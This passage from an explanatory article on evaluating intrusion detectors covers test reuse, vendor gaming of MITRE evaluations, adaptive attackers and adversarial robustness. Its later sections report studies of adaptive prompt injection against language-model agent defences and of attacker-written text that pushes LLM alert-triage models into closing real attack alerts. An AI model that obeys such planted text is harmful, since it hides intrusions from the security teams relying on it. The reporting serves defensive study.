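One reason may be that competitors are trying to build good models, not to extract the labels. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues (2019) add that good models make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand of them amount to far fewer independent attempts.

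### Why intrusion detection may differ

ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 separate photographs in 1,000 categories. An intrusion dataset may have a million attack flows from ten runs of an attack tool. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent samples that would be equally informative:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of flows per run, and ρ is the correlation between a detector's results on two flows from the same run. With a million flows from ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 20.

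Ignoring constants, the Ladder's error after 1,000 submissions would be about 0.07 with 50,000 independent samples. With 20 samples it would be about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Accidental overfitting would also be easier with so few samples, because fixing one missed run would raise recall by a tenth.

This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that detectors are overfitted. Researchers could test for that by copying the image experiment. They would keep every version of a detector, stage the same attack types again by the same procedure, and run all the versions on both recordings. If later versions improve on the old recording but not on the new one, reuse of the old recording is the likely cause. If every version scores lower on the new recording by about the same amount, the new recording is probably harder. The intrusion studies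 in the previous section can't settle this because they changed the dataset or the split, not the number of tuning rounds.

### Ten attack types written after tuning

Canale's simulation is a closely related test of how well tuning on known attack types carries over to new ones. Canale finalised the rules and the exceptions that silence them on routine activity before writing the last ten attack types. The table shows recall on the 16 earlier types and on the ten later ones, with each method at its own alert threshold.

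| Method | 16 types known during tuning | Ten later types |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned rules | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Fusion of signals about one person or machine | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Severe alerts sent directly, the rest fused | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Fusion over linked people and machines (graph fusion) | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Detection rates fell much less on new samples of the same attack types. Canale's complete pipeline, which ends with a language model, found 61% of attacks in three simulated worlds and 57% in three more generated after the configuration was final, a difference that chance could explain. In the first three worlds, however, it found 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types but only 14 of 81 of the later types.

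One good result, however, did not hold on the fresh worlds. The language model had ruled on 25 detected attacks in the first three worlds and lost none, but it lost four of 23 in the new ones. Canale therefore attributes the perfect record to the first three worlds rather than to the pipeline.

The later attack types may also be harder to detect. Eight of the first 16, but none of the later ten, are attacks inside software containers, where a single system call can reveal the attacker. Three of the later types (bulk reads from two databases and a spike in copying between sites) appear only as unusual volume in one log, and no method that worked within an alert budget caught any of them. A model of event sequences was almost the only method to catch three others: an account that appears in two distant cities within minutes, a laptop that regularly contacts an outside host, and a misuse of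 computing quotas. None of the methods in the table includes a sequence model. If graph fusion caught none of these six types, it must have found about three quarters of the attacks of the other four types to reach its recall of 0.30.

But an attack that existing rules miss isn't necessarily hard to detect. After noticing the gap in the volume attacks, Canale added a baseline for how much each account normally reads from each table at each hour, and a similar one for copying between sites. The recommended pipeline's detection stage then found 29 of the 39 volume attacks instead of none, with no extra false alarms. The attacks hadn't changed, so the missing baselines explain most of the earlier misses. However, those three attack types no longer count as held out, and Canale presents the result as a targeted fix, not as evidence of generalisation.

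A full control would swap the two groups of attack types. A second team that knew only the later ten would write and tune its own rules, and researchers would test both sets of rules on all 26 types. If the second team's rules found most of the later attacks and few of the earlier ones, tuning would explain the loss. If both sets did badly on the later ten, the explanation would be that those attacks are harder to detect. Repeating the experiment with random divisions of the 26 types would show whether the result depended on one unlucky grouping.

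### How MITRE's evaluations work

Commercial detectors go through a similar cycle of testing and tuning, with sales at stake. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs the best-known public test. Its ATT&CK framework catalogues attackers' tactics, such as stealing credentials, and the techniques used to carry out each tactic. Since 2019 its ATT&CK Evaluations have tested commercial products against imitations of real attackers. Most of these products do endpoint detection and response, monitoring computers and acting on threats.

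In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti describes how three teams prepare for an evaluation. One studies an attacker's methods from public reports and malware samples. Another builds the tools and carries out a complete break-in on an imitation of a victim's network. The third works out what a product should detect and how to reduce false alarms.

MITRE then records what each product reported at each small step of the attack. A product may only log the raw activity, which MITRE calls telemetry, or it may raise a detection that explains the activity in general terms, by tactic, or by specific technique. Sophos, a security vendor, says these three kinds of detection together make up "analytic coverage".

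Vendors volunteer for MITRE's test and know in advance which attacker it will imitate. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) calls it a kind of open-book test and says vendors can also adjust their products during it. This suits an exercise meant to improve products. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* describes a collaboration with each vendor, without "scores, rankings, or ratings".

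MITRE imitates different attackers each year, so vendors can't keep tuning to the same test. Because the tests change, Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) against using the results to track products over time. But advance notice lets vendors prepare for one attacker's known methods, so even a new test doesn't measure how products perform against an unexpected attack.

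### How several vendors reached 100%

MITRE publishes several measures but no overall score, so vendors can choose which measure to advertise. Suppose a product logs all 100 steps of an attack, raises a detection for 80 and identifies the exact technique for 60. Its vendor can truthfully advertise 100% visibility, while a competitor that compares technique-level detections will report 60% for the same product.

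Something similar happened in 2023. According to Techzine, Palo Alto Networks was the only vendor to claim a perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% because they counted some steps that their products had logged without raising an alert. The average detection rate that year was 73%.

MITRE Engenuity announced that its 2024 evaluations would include background noise and measures of efficiency. MITRE also stopped counting telemetry as a detection, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. These changes should have made a high score more meaningful. Techzine reports that some vendors responded by choosing settings that turned all kinds of noise into alerts.

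The market research firm Forrester found that one product raised more than a million alerts for three attack scenarios. The number of high- or critical-severity alerts ranged from under ten for some vendors to over 5,000 for one. A buyer who looked only at detection rates would have missed this difference, which could determine whether analysts ever reach the real alert.

Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024) also objects that some of the techniques can be harmless. Administrators open Unix command shells all the time, for example, and MITRE used another listed technique, running AppleScript, to generate benign noise. A product that raises an alert for every such action will score well on the attack steps but overwhelm a real security team.

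Forrester analyst Allie Mellen, quoted in SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025), suggested that vendors who claim 100% have probably shown only flattering parts of the results, used unrealistic settings or treated the exercise as a competition. She was speaking about vendors in general, and readers cannot tell from a 100% figure alone which of these, if any, a particular vendor did.

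### Fewer participants and quieter alerts

About 30 vendors took part in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all said they would skip the 2025 round, and gave similar reasons. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to prioritise its product and engineering work, Palo Alto Networks said it was changing the focus of its engineering and testing resources, and Microsoft said it wanted to concentrate on its own security programme and new products.

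Other people in the industry gave less flattering explanations to Infosecurity Magazine or on LinkedIn. Clancy agreed that the test takes a lot of staff time, but conceded that MITRE may also have made it too hard and had let its annual planning forum with vendors lapse. A product manager at another vendor pointed out that MITRE has recorded alert volumes since 2024, which makes the test difficult to tune for. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which stayed in, called the evaluations "vendor theater" and thought that budget pressure on MITRE had given some vendors a chance to step back. Nobody outside the three companies can tell how much each reason mattered.

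In its 2025 round, MITRE shifted the detection test towards "high-fidelity alerts that deliver actionable context" and put more weight on blocking attacks (MITRE, 2025). It imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group, and included attacks on cloud services for the first time. One test contained only harmless activity. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos wrongly blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test because legitimate administration was too hard to distinguish from the attack.

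Alert volumes still varied widely. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of detections in each scenario because their products grouped related alerts into single cases. Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds, though Forrester notes that many were of low or medium severity and that the products may hide some of them from analysts. Sophos advertised "100% detection", which is consistent with the false positives because detection and blocking were tested separately, but a buyer needs both results.

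The average detection rate in 2025 was close to 100%. Techzine links this to the departure of weaker participants, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. In 2024, about two thirds of the 19 vendors detected less than half of the attack steps, leaving about six that did better. So at least five of the 11 vendors in 2025 had either scored below half or not taken part the year before. CrowdStrike was one that had not taken part. The others may have improved their products, prepared better for the test or benefited from the new rules, but the published averages can't separate these effects.

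MITRE planned to revive the vendor forum for 2026 and set up an advisory council in February. In May, Field Effect (2026) announced that it would take part without "artificial optimization or scenario-specific adjustments", and in the same announcement advertised its detections on 100% of the attack steps in 2024. MITRE does not seem to have published the 2026 results by early December. It released the previous year's results on 10 December.

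Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos are among the vendors that have joined PIVOT, a new test run by the British company SE Labs (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). PIVOT follows each attack from start to finish and distinguishes a product that stops an intruder early from one that raises an alert while the intruder moves on. Analysts from Forrester and Gartner will check the evidence before publication, which SE Labs expects in January 2027. Vendors see their results early so that they can fix gaps. That should help their customers, but it would also make a later test with the same attacks easier for the vendors that took part.

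### An antivirus product most customers did not have

A test result can also be accurate for a product that few people use. In April 2015 the testing organisations AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of cheating. The versions Qihoo submitted had a detection engine licensed from Bitdefender switched on by default and Qihoo's own engine switched off. The versions for its main markets had Qihoo's engine on and Bitdefender's off. The testers said the main-market settings gave users considerably less protection and made false positives more likely.

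Users could change the engines, but most people keep the default settings. The testers withdrew the certifications they had awarded Qihoo that year. Qihoo acknowledged the different configuration but rejected the accusation. Shortly afterwards, the same testers reported that another Chinese company, Tencent, had added optimisations that improved its test results but did little for ordinary users.

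In the Qihoo case, buying the product as a customer would have exposed the difference between the version tested and the version sold. A larger or fresher set of malware would have produced the same misleading score, because no attack data had leaked and the detector had not overfitted.

### Which tuning helps customers

Vendors can prepare for a test without cheating. Clancy defends MITRE's harder tests partly by arguing that vendors upgrade their products before the test and again after the results. Whether customers benefit depends on what the vendor changes and whether the change reaches them.

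| Change made for a test | Likely effect on the score | Likely effect for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Collect cloud sign-in records and ship the feature to everyone | Rises | Better detection of account theft |
| Gather related alerts into one case | Little change in detection rate | Less work for analysts |
| Add a rule for the exact file used in the test | Rises | Almost none once attackers change the file |
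| Turn background noise into alerts | Rises if nobody counts false alarms | More work, and real alerts are easier to miss |
| Switch on an engine that customers don't get by default | Rises | None |

Canale's volume baselines are among the useful changes, even though they came from studying the test's failures. They detect bulk reading at an unusual hour, which an attacker can't hide simply by renaming a file.

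To measure how much of the tuning helps customers rather than only raising the public score, a tester could buy the product before and after the tuning and run both versions on unannounced attacks, with default settings and the same limit on false alarms. If the public score rose by 20 points and recall on the unannounced attacks rose by 15, most of the gain reached customers, but if recall rose by only one point, nearly all of the gain was limited to the public test.

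## What a score means when attackers respond to the detector

Unannounced attacks are a fairer test than attacks a vendor has prepared for, but the tester still chooses them without looking at the detector. A real attacker may find out what the detector misses and attack that way, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Recall measured on the tester's attacks may then be higher than recall against that attacker.

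### Average recall and worst-case recall

Recall on a fixed attack set is an average. Write r(a) for the probability that the detector flags attack a, and w(a) for that attack's share of the test. Then

fixed recall = Σ w(a) r(a)

An adaptive attacker ignores the test's mix and picks the attack that the detector is least likely to flag. The defender then gets

adaptive recall = min r(a), over all attacks a in T

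where T is the set of attacks that the threat model allows. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change, can query and can spend. T includes only attacks that still achieve the attacker's goal. Without that condition, the minimum would be an "attack" that does nothing.

Adding a thousand easy attacks to a test raises the average but does not change the minimum. Giving the attacker more knowledge or money enlarges T, which can lower the minimum but cannot raise it. An adaptive recall of 0.6 therefore means little unless the threat model is reported with it.

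T is usually too large to search completely, so a tester tries some of its attacks. The lowest recall found is only an upper limit on adaptive recall, because a more patient attacker might find an attack that lowers recall further.

### Two routes into a network

Suppose attackers can enter a network by route A or route B, and a defender is choosing between two detectors that raise the same number of false alarms.

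| | Recall on route A | Recall on route B | Benchmark with 90% route A | Attacker picks the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.895 | 0.40 |
| Detector 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Detector 1 leads by 27.5 points on the benchmark but trails by 20 points against an attacker who picks the weaker route. Its benchmark lead depends on route A making up more than 53% of the attacks, and an attacker who is free to choose a route isn't bound by that mix.

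The defender can do better than either detector by choosing between them at random. If the defender uses detector 1 with probability p, the recall is

- route A: 0.60 + 0.35p
- route B: 0.80 − 0.40p

Raising p increases recall on one route and lowers it on the other, so worst-case recall is highest when the two are equal. This happens at p = 0.20/0.75, or about 27%, where recall is 0.69 on both routes. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows p, but not if the attacker can tell which detector is running. It also covers only one attempt. An attacker who makes five attempts, each against a fresh random choice of detector, gets at least one through 84% of the time, though alerts from the other attempts may have ended the campaign by then.

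Running both detectors all the time would catch at least 95% of attacks on route A and 80% on route B. It would also send analysts both sets of false alarms, which may exceed the alert budget.

Randomising is a standard strategy in security games. Dritsoula (2017) notes that most games in earlier work have a single equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and that the players randomise in it. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied a defender who has two classifiers and an attacker who reconstructs the defender's rule from its past decisions. They found that the defender should usually either choose evenly between the two or always use the more accurate one, although they had expected the best mix to shift gradually towards the more accurate classifier as its advantage grew. Choosing evenly is best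 against targeted attacks, and always using the more accurate classifier is typically best against indiscriminate ones.

In their simplest model, the defender mixes evenly if

βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two error rates, Δ is the share of events on which the classifiers disagree, and β is the weight the defender puts on misleading the attacker. With error rates of 5% and 3% and disagreement on 6% of events, mixing is best once β exceeds a quarter. The 27% in the two-route example differs from an even split because that attacker chooses between routes with known recall, instead of attacking a reconstructed classifier. Vorobeychik and Li also found that the benefit shrinks as training data grows, because the two classifiers become more alike and the attacker loses less by guessing wrong.

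### When adapting is worth the attacker's effort

In the two-route example, the attacker loses nothing by switching routes. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) built an early formal model in which the attacker does lose something by making changes, and they listed intrusion detection among its uses. The model has two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones. Adversary can alter only malicious events. Each feature it changes lowers its utility, but it gains if Classifier then accepts the event as innocent.

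They studied naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature and flags an event if the total passes a threshold. Suppose an intrusion is 3 points above the threshold and the attacker could make these changes:

| Change | Lowers the total by | Costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Spread the activity over more days | 2.0 | 3 |
| Work only in office hours | 1.5 | 1 |
| Work from a machine the staff already use | 2.5 | 4 |

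No single change is enough to evade the detector. The lowest-cost combination that works is to attack during office hours and spread the work over more days, which lowers the total by 3.5 and costs 4. An attacker will do this if evasion is worth more than 4, and otherwise will leave the attack unchanged. A defender can therefore keep an attack visible without making evasion impossible, as long as evasion costs the attacker more than it is worth.

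The classifier then chooses the best rule for the altered attacks. In Dalvi and colleagues' tests on spam, this approach sometimes did far better than ordinary training. Because computing a full equilibrium is usually impractical, they mainly analysed one move by each side, and they assumed that each side knows the other's costs.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, have the defender commit first. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A player called Contestant sees f and may change an input x into Δ(x) at a cost c. The payoffs are

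- Contestant: f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)), on average
- Jury: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

where h(x) is the correct label of the original input. Being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2 to Contestant, so Contestant changes an input only if the cheapest acceptable version costs less than 2. The highest payoff Jury can reach is called the strategic maximum. It takes the place of ordinary accuracy, which assumes that nobody changes anything.

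For example, suppose that a machine contacting 100 or more others a minute is scanning the network, that slower machines are harmless, and that a machine loses 0.1 for each contact per minute it gives up. If Jury rejects machines at 100 or above, a scanner at 118 can drop to 99 at a loss of 1.9 and pass. If Jury instead rejects everything above 80, even the slowest scanner would lose 2 by slowing down enough to pass, which isn't worth it. Harmless machines between 81 and 99 can slow to 80 at a loss of 1.9 or less, so Jury makes no mistakes.

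That last step suits school admissions, Hardt and colleagues' own example, better than a computer network. Employees don't know where the threshold is and won't slow their machines down to stay under it, so a threshold of 80 would flag every harmless machine above it. Dalvi and colleagues assume that innocent events stay the same, which is closer to intrusion detection. Under that assumption, guarding against adaptation usually means more false alarms, and a detector built to withstand attackers can score worse on a fixed test.

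Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier once spammers did even a little gaming, including when the estimated costs were wrong. They also give fast algorithms that come close to the strategic maximum for some kinds of cost, but they prove that, under standard assumptions, even approximating it is computationally intractable for costs in general.

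Both models assume the attacker knows the classifier exactly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call perfect knowledge unrealistic, ask how much an attacker can find out, and give efficient ways to reconstruct linear classifiers. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Contestant also has to estimate the classifier from data. Secrecy helps less than one might hope, because Vorobeychik and Li prove that if a defender can learn a rule efficiently from examples, an attacker can reconstruct it efficiently from enough of its decisions. On a live network, however, an attacker often can't see enough decisions to do this.

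### Adaptive attacks on prompt-injection defences

Some of the clearest measurements come from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in web pages, emails or other material that a language-model agent reads. Like an intrusion detector, a defence against prompt injection has to separate hostile content from harmless content.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven existing defences and a new one, RETA, against fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed attacks came from existing benchmarks and were not adapted to the defence. The adaptive attackers saw how the defended agent behaved and revised their attempts, but could not see inside the model. For each defence, the table gives the success rate of the best attack of each kind on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

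| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% |

Across the seven existing defences, the average rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

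The ranking of the defences also changed under adaptive attacks. PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text, beat Sandwiching, which surrounds the text with reminders, on all five fixed attacks but lost to it on all six adaptive ones. Someone choosing between them from the fixed results would have picked PIGuard, which an adaptive attacker beat half the time. PromptGuard cut the best fixed attack's success by 15 points but did not reduce the best adaptive attack's success. He and colleagues attribute such failures to defences that check whether text resembles known injections, because an attacker can reword the text without changing its purpose.

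The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Some of the rise would probably have appeared with fixed attacks on those 40. The undefended model's rate rose by 11 points with no defence to adapt to, which gives a rough idea of how much. That is too small to explain PIGuard's rise of 44 points. With 40 cases, a rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 8 points, so small differences in the last column mean little.

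Fixed scores were still of some use here, since MetaSecAlign was the best of the seven existing defences on both measures. RETA did better, staying below 10% against every adaptive attack on both models. However, its developers also ran the test, and other attackers may find weaknesses that these six attacks did not expose.

### Adaptive attacks on alert triage and malware detection

Canale measured the same effect in alert triage. The attacker was a program that could write text into fields an intruder legitimately controls. It saw only the triage model's verdict and could then try again. It succeeded if the model closed an alert about a real attack.

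Fixed text written in advance almost never worked. It caused Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small commercial model, to close one case and the stronger Gemini 4 to close none. A tester who stopped there would have judged both models nearly immune. Against the adaptive attacker, the results were:

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed with no added text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
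| Share of the rest closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Share of the rest closed by the last attempt | 56% (eight attempts) | 17% (four attempts) |
| The same, with a limit on what the model may close | 30% | 8% |

The limit is a fixed policy that lets the model close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score is below 0.9.

The percentages leave out cases that the models closed without encouragement from an attacker. With these included, Canale's figures imply that flash-lite eventually closed about 74% of the attackable cases and Gemini 4 about 29%. Much of the damage to flash-lite came from retries, so an attacker who never learned the verdict would have achieved considerably less. Retries added nothing against Gemini 4, although it faced only half as many.

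An attack stays visible as long as one of its alerts does, and Canale's complete pipeline sends high-risk alerts straight to analysts, bypassing the model. With four rounds of feedback, the adaptive attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted. With so few attacks, the true rate of hidden attacks could still be as high as 35%. Even so, the result suggests that judging a whole system by one weak component can make it look weaker than it is.

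Adaptation also had a limited effect on MalConv, the malware detector that reads raw bytes. Published evasion methods that don't use the model's internals succeeded on at most 1% of files. An attacker with full access to the model evaded it with 2.6% of files, and with 16.8% when allowed to add ten times as much data. MalConv did far worse on benign files from an unfamiliar toolchain, even with no attacker involved.

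### Adaptive attacks on network detectors

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares a random forest and two neural networks trained on 1.2 million flows from internet-connected devices. The forest was the most accurate on unaltered data, at 99.98%. Raj and colleagues then changed each feature by up to a hundredth of a standard deviation, in the direction most likely to cause errors. The forest's accuracy fell to about 27%, while one of the neural networks kept 95.5%. They call this the "False Champion Problem". The forest even had the easier test, because they designed its changes to mislead a neural network instead of the forest itself.

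Accuracy is an awkward measure of how well a detector withstands attackers. It counts benign flows, which Raj and colleagues altered along with the attacks, although an attacker has no reason to make benign traffic look malicious. It also counts an attack as an error if the detector flags it as the wrong kind of attack. Benign flows make up 26.7% of the dataset, which is almost exactly the forest's accuracy under attack. A forest that called everything benign, and so missed every attack, would get that score, but so could one that still flagged many attacks under the wrong names.

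*A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of attacks missed by a detector trained by reinforcement learning on CICIDS2018. The detector's test accuracy was 99.78%. The attacker knew the model completely and applied one precomputed change to every attack flow. The detector missed between 16% and 20% of attacks when the change was small and about 90% when it was largest. Even with the largest change, its accuracy was still around 65% because it continued to classify benign traffic correctly.

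Of these results, only the comparison by Raj and colleagues shows a reversed ranking of network detectors. It is also the most open to the objection that no attacker could make the changes.

### Could a real attacker make these changes?

The features in Raj and colleagues' data include the flow's identifier and its timestamp. Their software turned each identifier into a number that an attacker can't control. The forest may have depended on these features, much as the boosted trees in Roy and Minu's experiment relied on timestamps. In that case, a tiny shift in the timestamp would confuse the forest, and the collapse would reveal a shortcut in the dataset rather than a way for an intruder to hide. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their changes may not correspond to possible traffic, and leave a realistic test to future work.

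Even features an attacker can influence depend on one another. A flow of 10 packets averaging 500 bytes must total 5,000 bytes. An attack that edits the feature table can change the average without changing the total, but no real traffic would produce that record. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026) checked evasions of a neural network for such contradictions. At the largest change they allowed, almost all the successful evasions that altered traffic volume, alone or with other features, broke at least one of the relationships they tested. None of the records they extracted from actual packets broke any. They conclude that fooling the classifier this way does not by itself show that the whole detection system is vulnerable.

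Zhang and colleagues measured how much such rules restrain an attacker. When they fixed the features an attacker can't change and recalculated the dependent ones, one standard attack lost more than half its effect, but their own attack still reached 90%. To turn a consistent record into an attack, somebody would still have to generate packets that produce the record and also do the intended harm.

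Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined what an intruder who already controls a machine inside a network could plausibly do. They consider five kinds of power:

| Power | How realistic they judge it |
|---|---|
| Reading or changing the training data | Unlikely, especially if a vendor holds the data |
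| Knowing the trained model | Unlikely, because the detector is among the best protected systems |
| Knowing the features | Partial knowledge is likely, since detectors use similar features |
| Seeing the detector's verdicts | Difficult, and usually limited to a few queries |
| Changing the input | Changing real traffic is realistic; editing features directly is not |

Attackers have trouble obtaining a detector's verdicts because alerts go to the security team. Every test query is also suspicious traffic that another defence might notice. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how an attacker can get around this by watching which connections get through, if the detector blocks traffic automatically, or by buying the same commercial product and testing it in private. Buying the product is expensive, and the target may use different settings.

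By these standards, much of the literature is unrealistic. Apruzzese and colleagues list about 40 published attack scenarios. Only five altered actual traffic, and more than a third assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of both the features and the model. The researchers worry that such work could wrongly persuade defenders that learned detectors are unreliable in general.

But the realistic attacks in their survey also sharply reduced detection. In one, the attacker altered real traffic, knew only some of the features and received no feedback, yet detection fell from 99.9% to 70%. In another, the attacker got feedback from a few dozen queries and evaded a botnet detector in almost 80% of cases. So the objection undermines many specific numbers, but it doesn't restore confidence in the original scores. Each result also needs a stated threat model, because 70% and 10% recall can both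 be correct for different attackers.

The other part of the objection is that real intruders have simpler methods than misleading a classifier. The attacker in the NCSA incident needed only a database account without a password, and the records show no sign that the attacker tried to mislead a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves note that an attacker could evade a detector simply by using malware unlike anything in its training data.

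This is a good reason to spend less effort on tiny changes to features, but not to trust a fixed score. An intruder who changes method does the same thing as the attacker in the two-route example. Canale's tuned pipeline missed most attacks of the types written after tuning, even though they weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who guessed that unusual methods draw less attention could achieve much of what a sophisticated evasion would. Most defenders should therefore include different ways of reaching the same goal in T before they include small numerical changes to one of them.

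Published scores rarely account for either kind of adaptation. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari et al., 2024), a survey of the field, reports that few studies of learned network detectors include adversarial attacks in their threat models. Researchers have given only partial attention to attacks designed to get around a particular defence.

### When a fixed score still ranks detectors correctly

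Many attackers never adapt to a particular detector. Someone who scans the whole internet for weak passwords gains little by studying one organisation's defences and can move on to the next address. Against such attackers, average recall is the right measure, provided the test has roughly the mix of attacks the defender faces. Vorobeychik and Li's result for indiscriminate attacks is consistent with this.

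Most organisations face both kinds of attacker. In the two-route example, suppose a share t of attackers pick the weaker route and the rest follow the benchmark's mix. Recall is then

- detector 1: 0.895(1 − t) + 0.40t
- detector 2: 0.62(1 − t) + 0.60t

If all attacks are equally harmful, Detector 1 remains the better choice until t reaches 58%. If an intrusion by an adaptive attacker does ten times as much damage as any other, the ranking reverses once adaptive attackers make up 12% of the total.

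A fixed score can also rank detectors correctly when attackers could adapt but find it too expensive. Suppose an undetected attack is worth V to the attacker. Against detector 1, moving from route A to route B raises the chance of escaping notice from 5% to 60%, which is worth 0.55V. Against detector 2, the useful move is from B to A, which raises the chance from 20% to 40% and is worth 0.20V. If attackers start out in the benchmark's proportions and a switch costs the same in either direction, the outcome depends on that cost:

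| Cost of switching routes | Recall of detector 1 | Recall of detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.55V | 0.895 | 0.62 |
| Between 0.20V and 0.55V | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Less than 0.20V | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the middle row, attackers adapt only to detector 1, because they have more to gain from studying a detector whose recall varies from route to route.

If one detector has higher recall than another on every route, it ranks higher both on average and in the worst case, whatever the attackers do. Buyers can then compare the two without estimating t or V. They can check whether recall is higher on every route only if the tester reports it separately for each type of attack, and the check covers only the types in the test.

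An attacker's incentive to evade a commercial detector also depends on how many organisations use it. Buying the product and finding a way past it takes roughly the same money and effort whether it protects ten companies or ten thousand, but the gain grows with the number of targets. A benchmark's correct ranking of two little-used products could therefore become wrong after one of them becomes popular, even if neither product has changed.

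## Evaluation and training methods that keep a score tied to coverage

No test can include every change that attackers will make, but developers can choose tests where memorising past data does little to raise a detector's score. They can also train the detector so that improvements are more likely to carry over to new attacks. Each method has drawbacks, and developers can over-optimise most of them too.

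### Testing on later data

A random split lets a detector train on traffic newer than its test traffic. A time-ordered split trains on earlier months and tests on later ones. *REFINE* (Costa, De Paola and colleagues, 2026) points out that information can still leak backwards in time. If a researcher shuffles the records or fits a preprocessing step to the whole dataset, future records influence training.

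They build on TESSERACT, a 2019 evaluation method for malware classifiers by Pendlebury and colleagues. It requires all training data to be older than the test data, benign and malicious test samples to come from the same periods, and the share of malware to be realistic. It then summarises a score f over N test periods as the area under time:

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

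A detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.40 has an AUT of 0.70. A detector that scores 0.70 every month has the same AUT but is clearly the better choice for month six. The monthly scores are therefore worth publishing alongside the AUT.

The main drawback is the wait for labelled data. To test detectors that keep learning, researchers usually use test-then-train, in which the detector classifies each batch of data before training on it. This avoids testing the detector on data it has already trained on, but assumes that labels arrive as soon as the batch ends. At NCSA, investigations took 53 days on average, so a realistic test would withhold labels for about two months.

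Developers can over-optimise AUT by tuning repeatedly on the same later months, or by ending the test before the detector decays. The choice of f also matters. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of Windows files and tested it on the next eleven. ROC-AUC never fell below 0.9986, so AUT with ROC-AUC as f would have been nearly perfect. But a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of benign files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

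### Held-out types and frozen thresholds

Holding out whole attack types from training measures how well a detector detects unfamiliar attacks more directly than testing on later months, which may contain the same attacks as earlier ones. However, developers lose training data, and somebody has to stage extra attacks. The effective sample is also small. If a detector tends to find all or none of the attacks of a type, a recall of 0.30 over ten types has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, however many alerts those types produce. Averaging recall over types instead of alerts keeps one common type from dominating the average.

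An attack type is no longer held out once a developer changes the detector because of its result. The usual remedy is to use one group of types for validation, to guide development, and keep another sealed for one final test. Ideally a different team writes the sealed types, because people who write both the rules and the attacks may think of the same tricks for both.

Thresholds should also be tested on data that was not used to set them. Canale set them on three simulated worlds and applied them unchanged to seven others. The tuned graph method kept its recall of 0.71, while the untuned version's recall fell from 0.18 to 0.11. The procedure also corrected an inflated recall figure for the tuned rules. These rules gave many alerts the same score, and the original calculation could stop partway through a group of ties. A real threshold must accept or reject the whole group, and applying this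 constraint lowered the rules' recall within the budget from 0.51 to 0.43.

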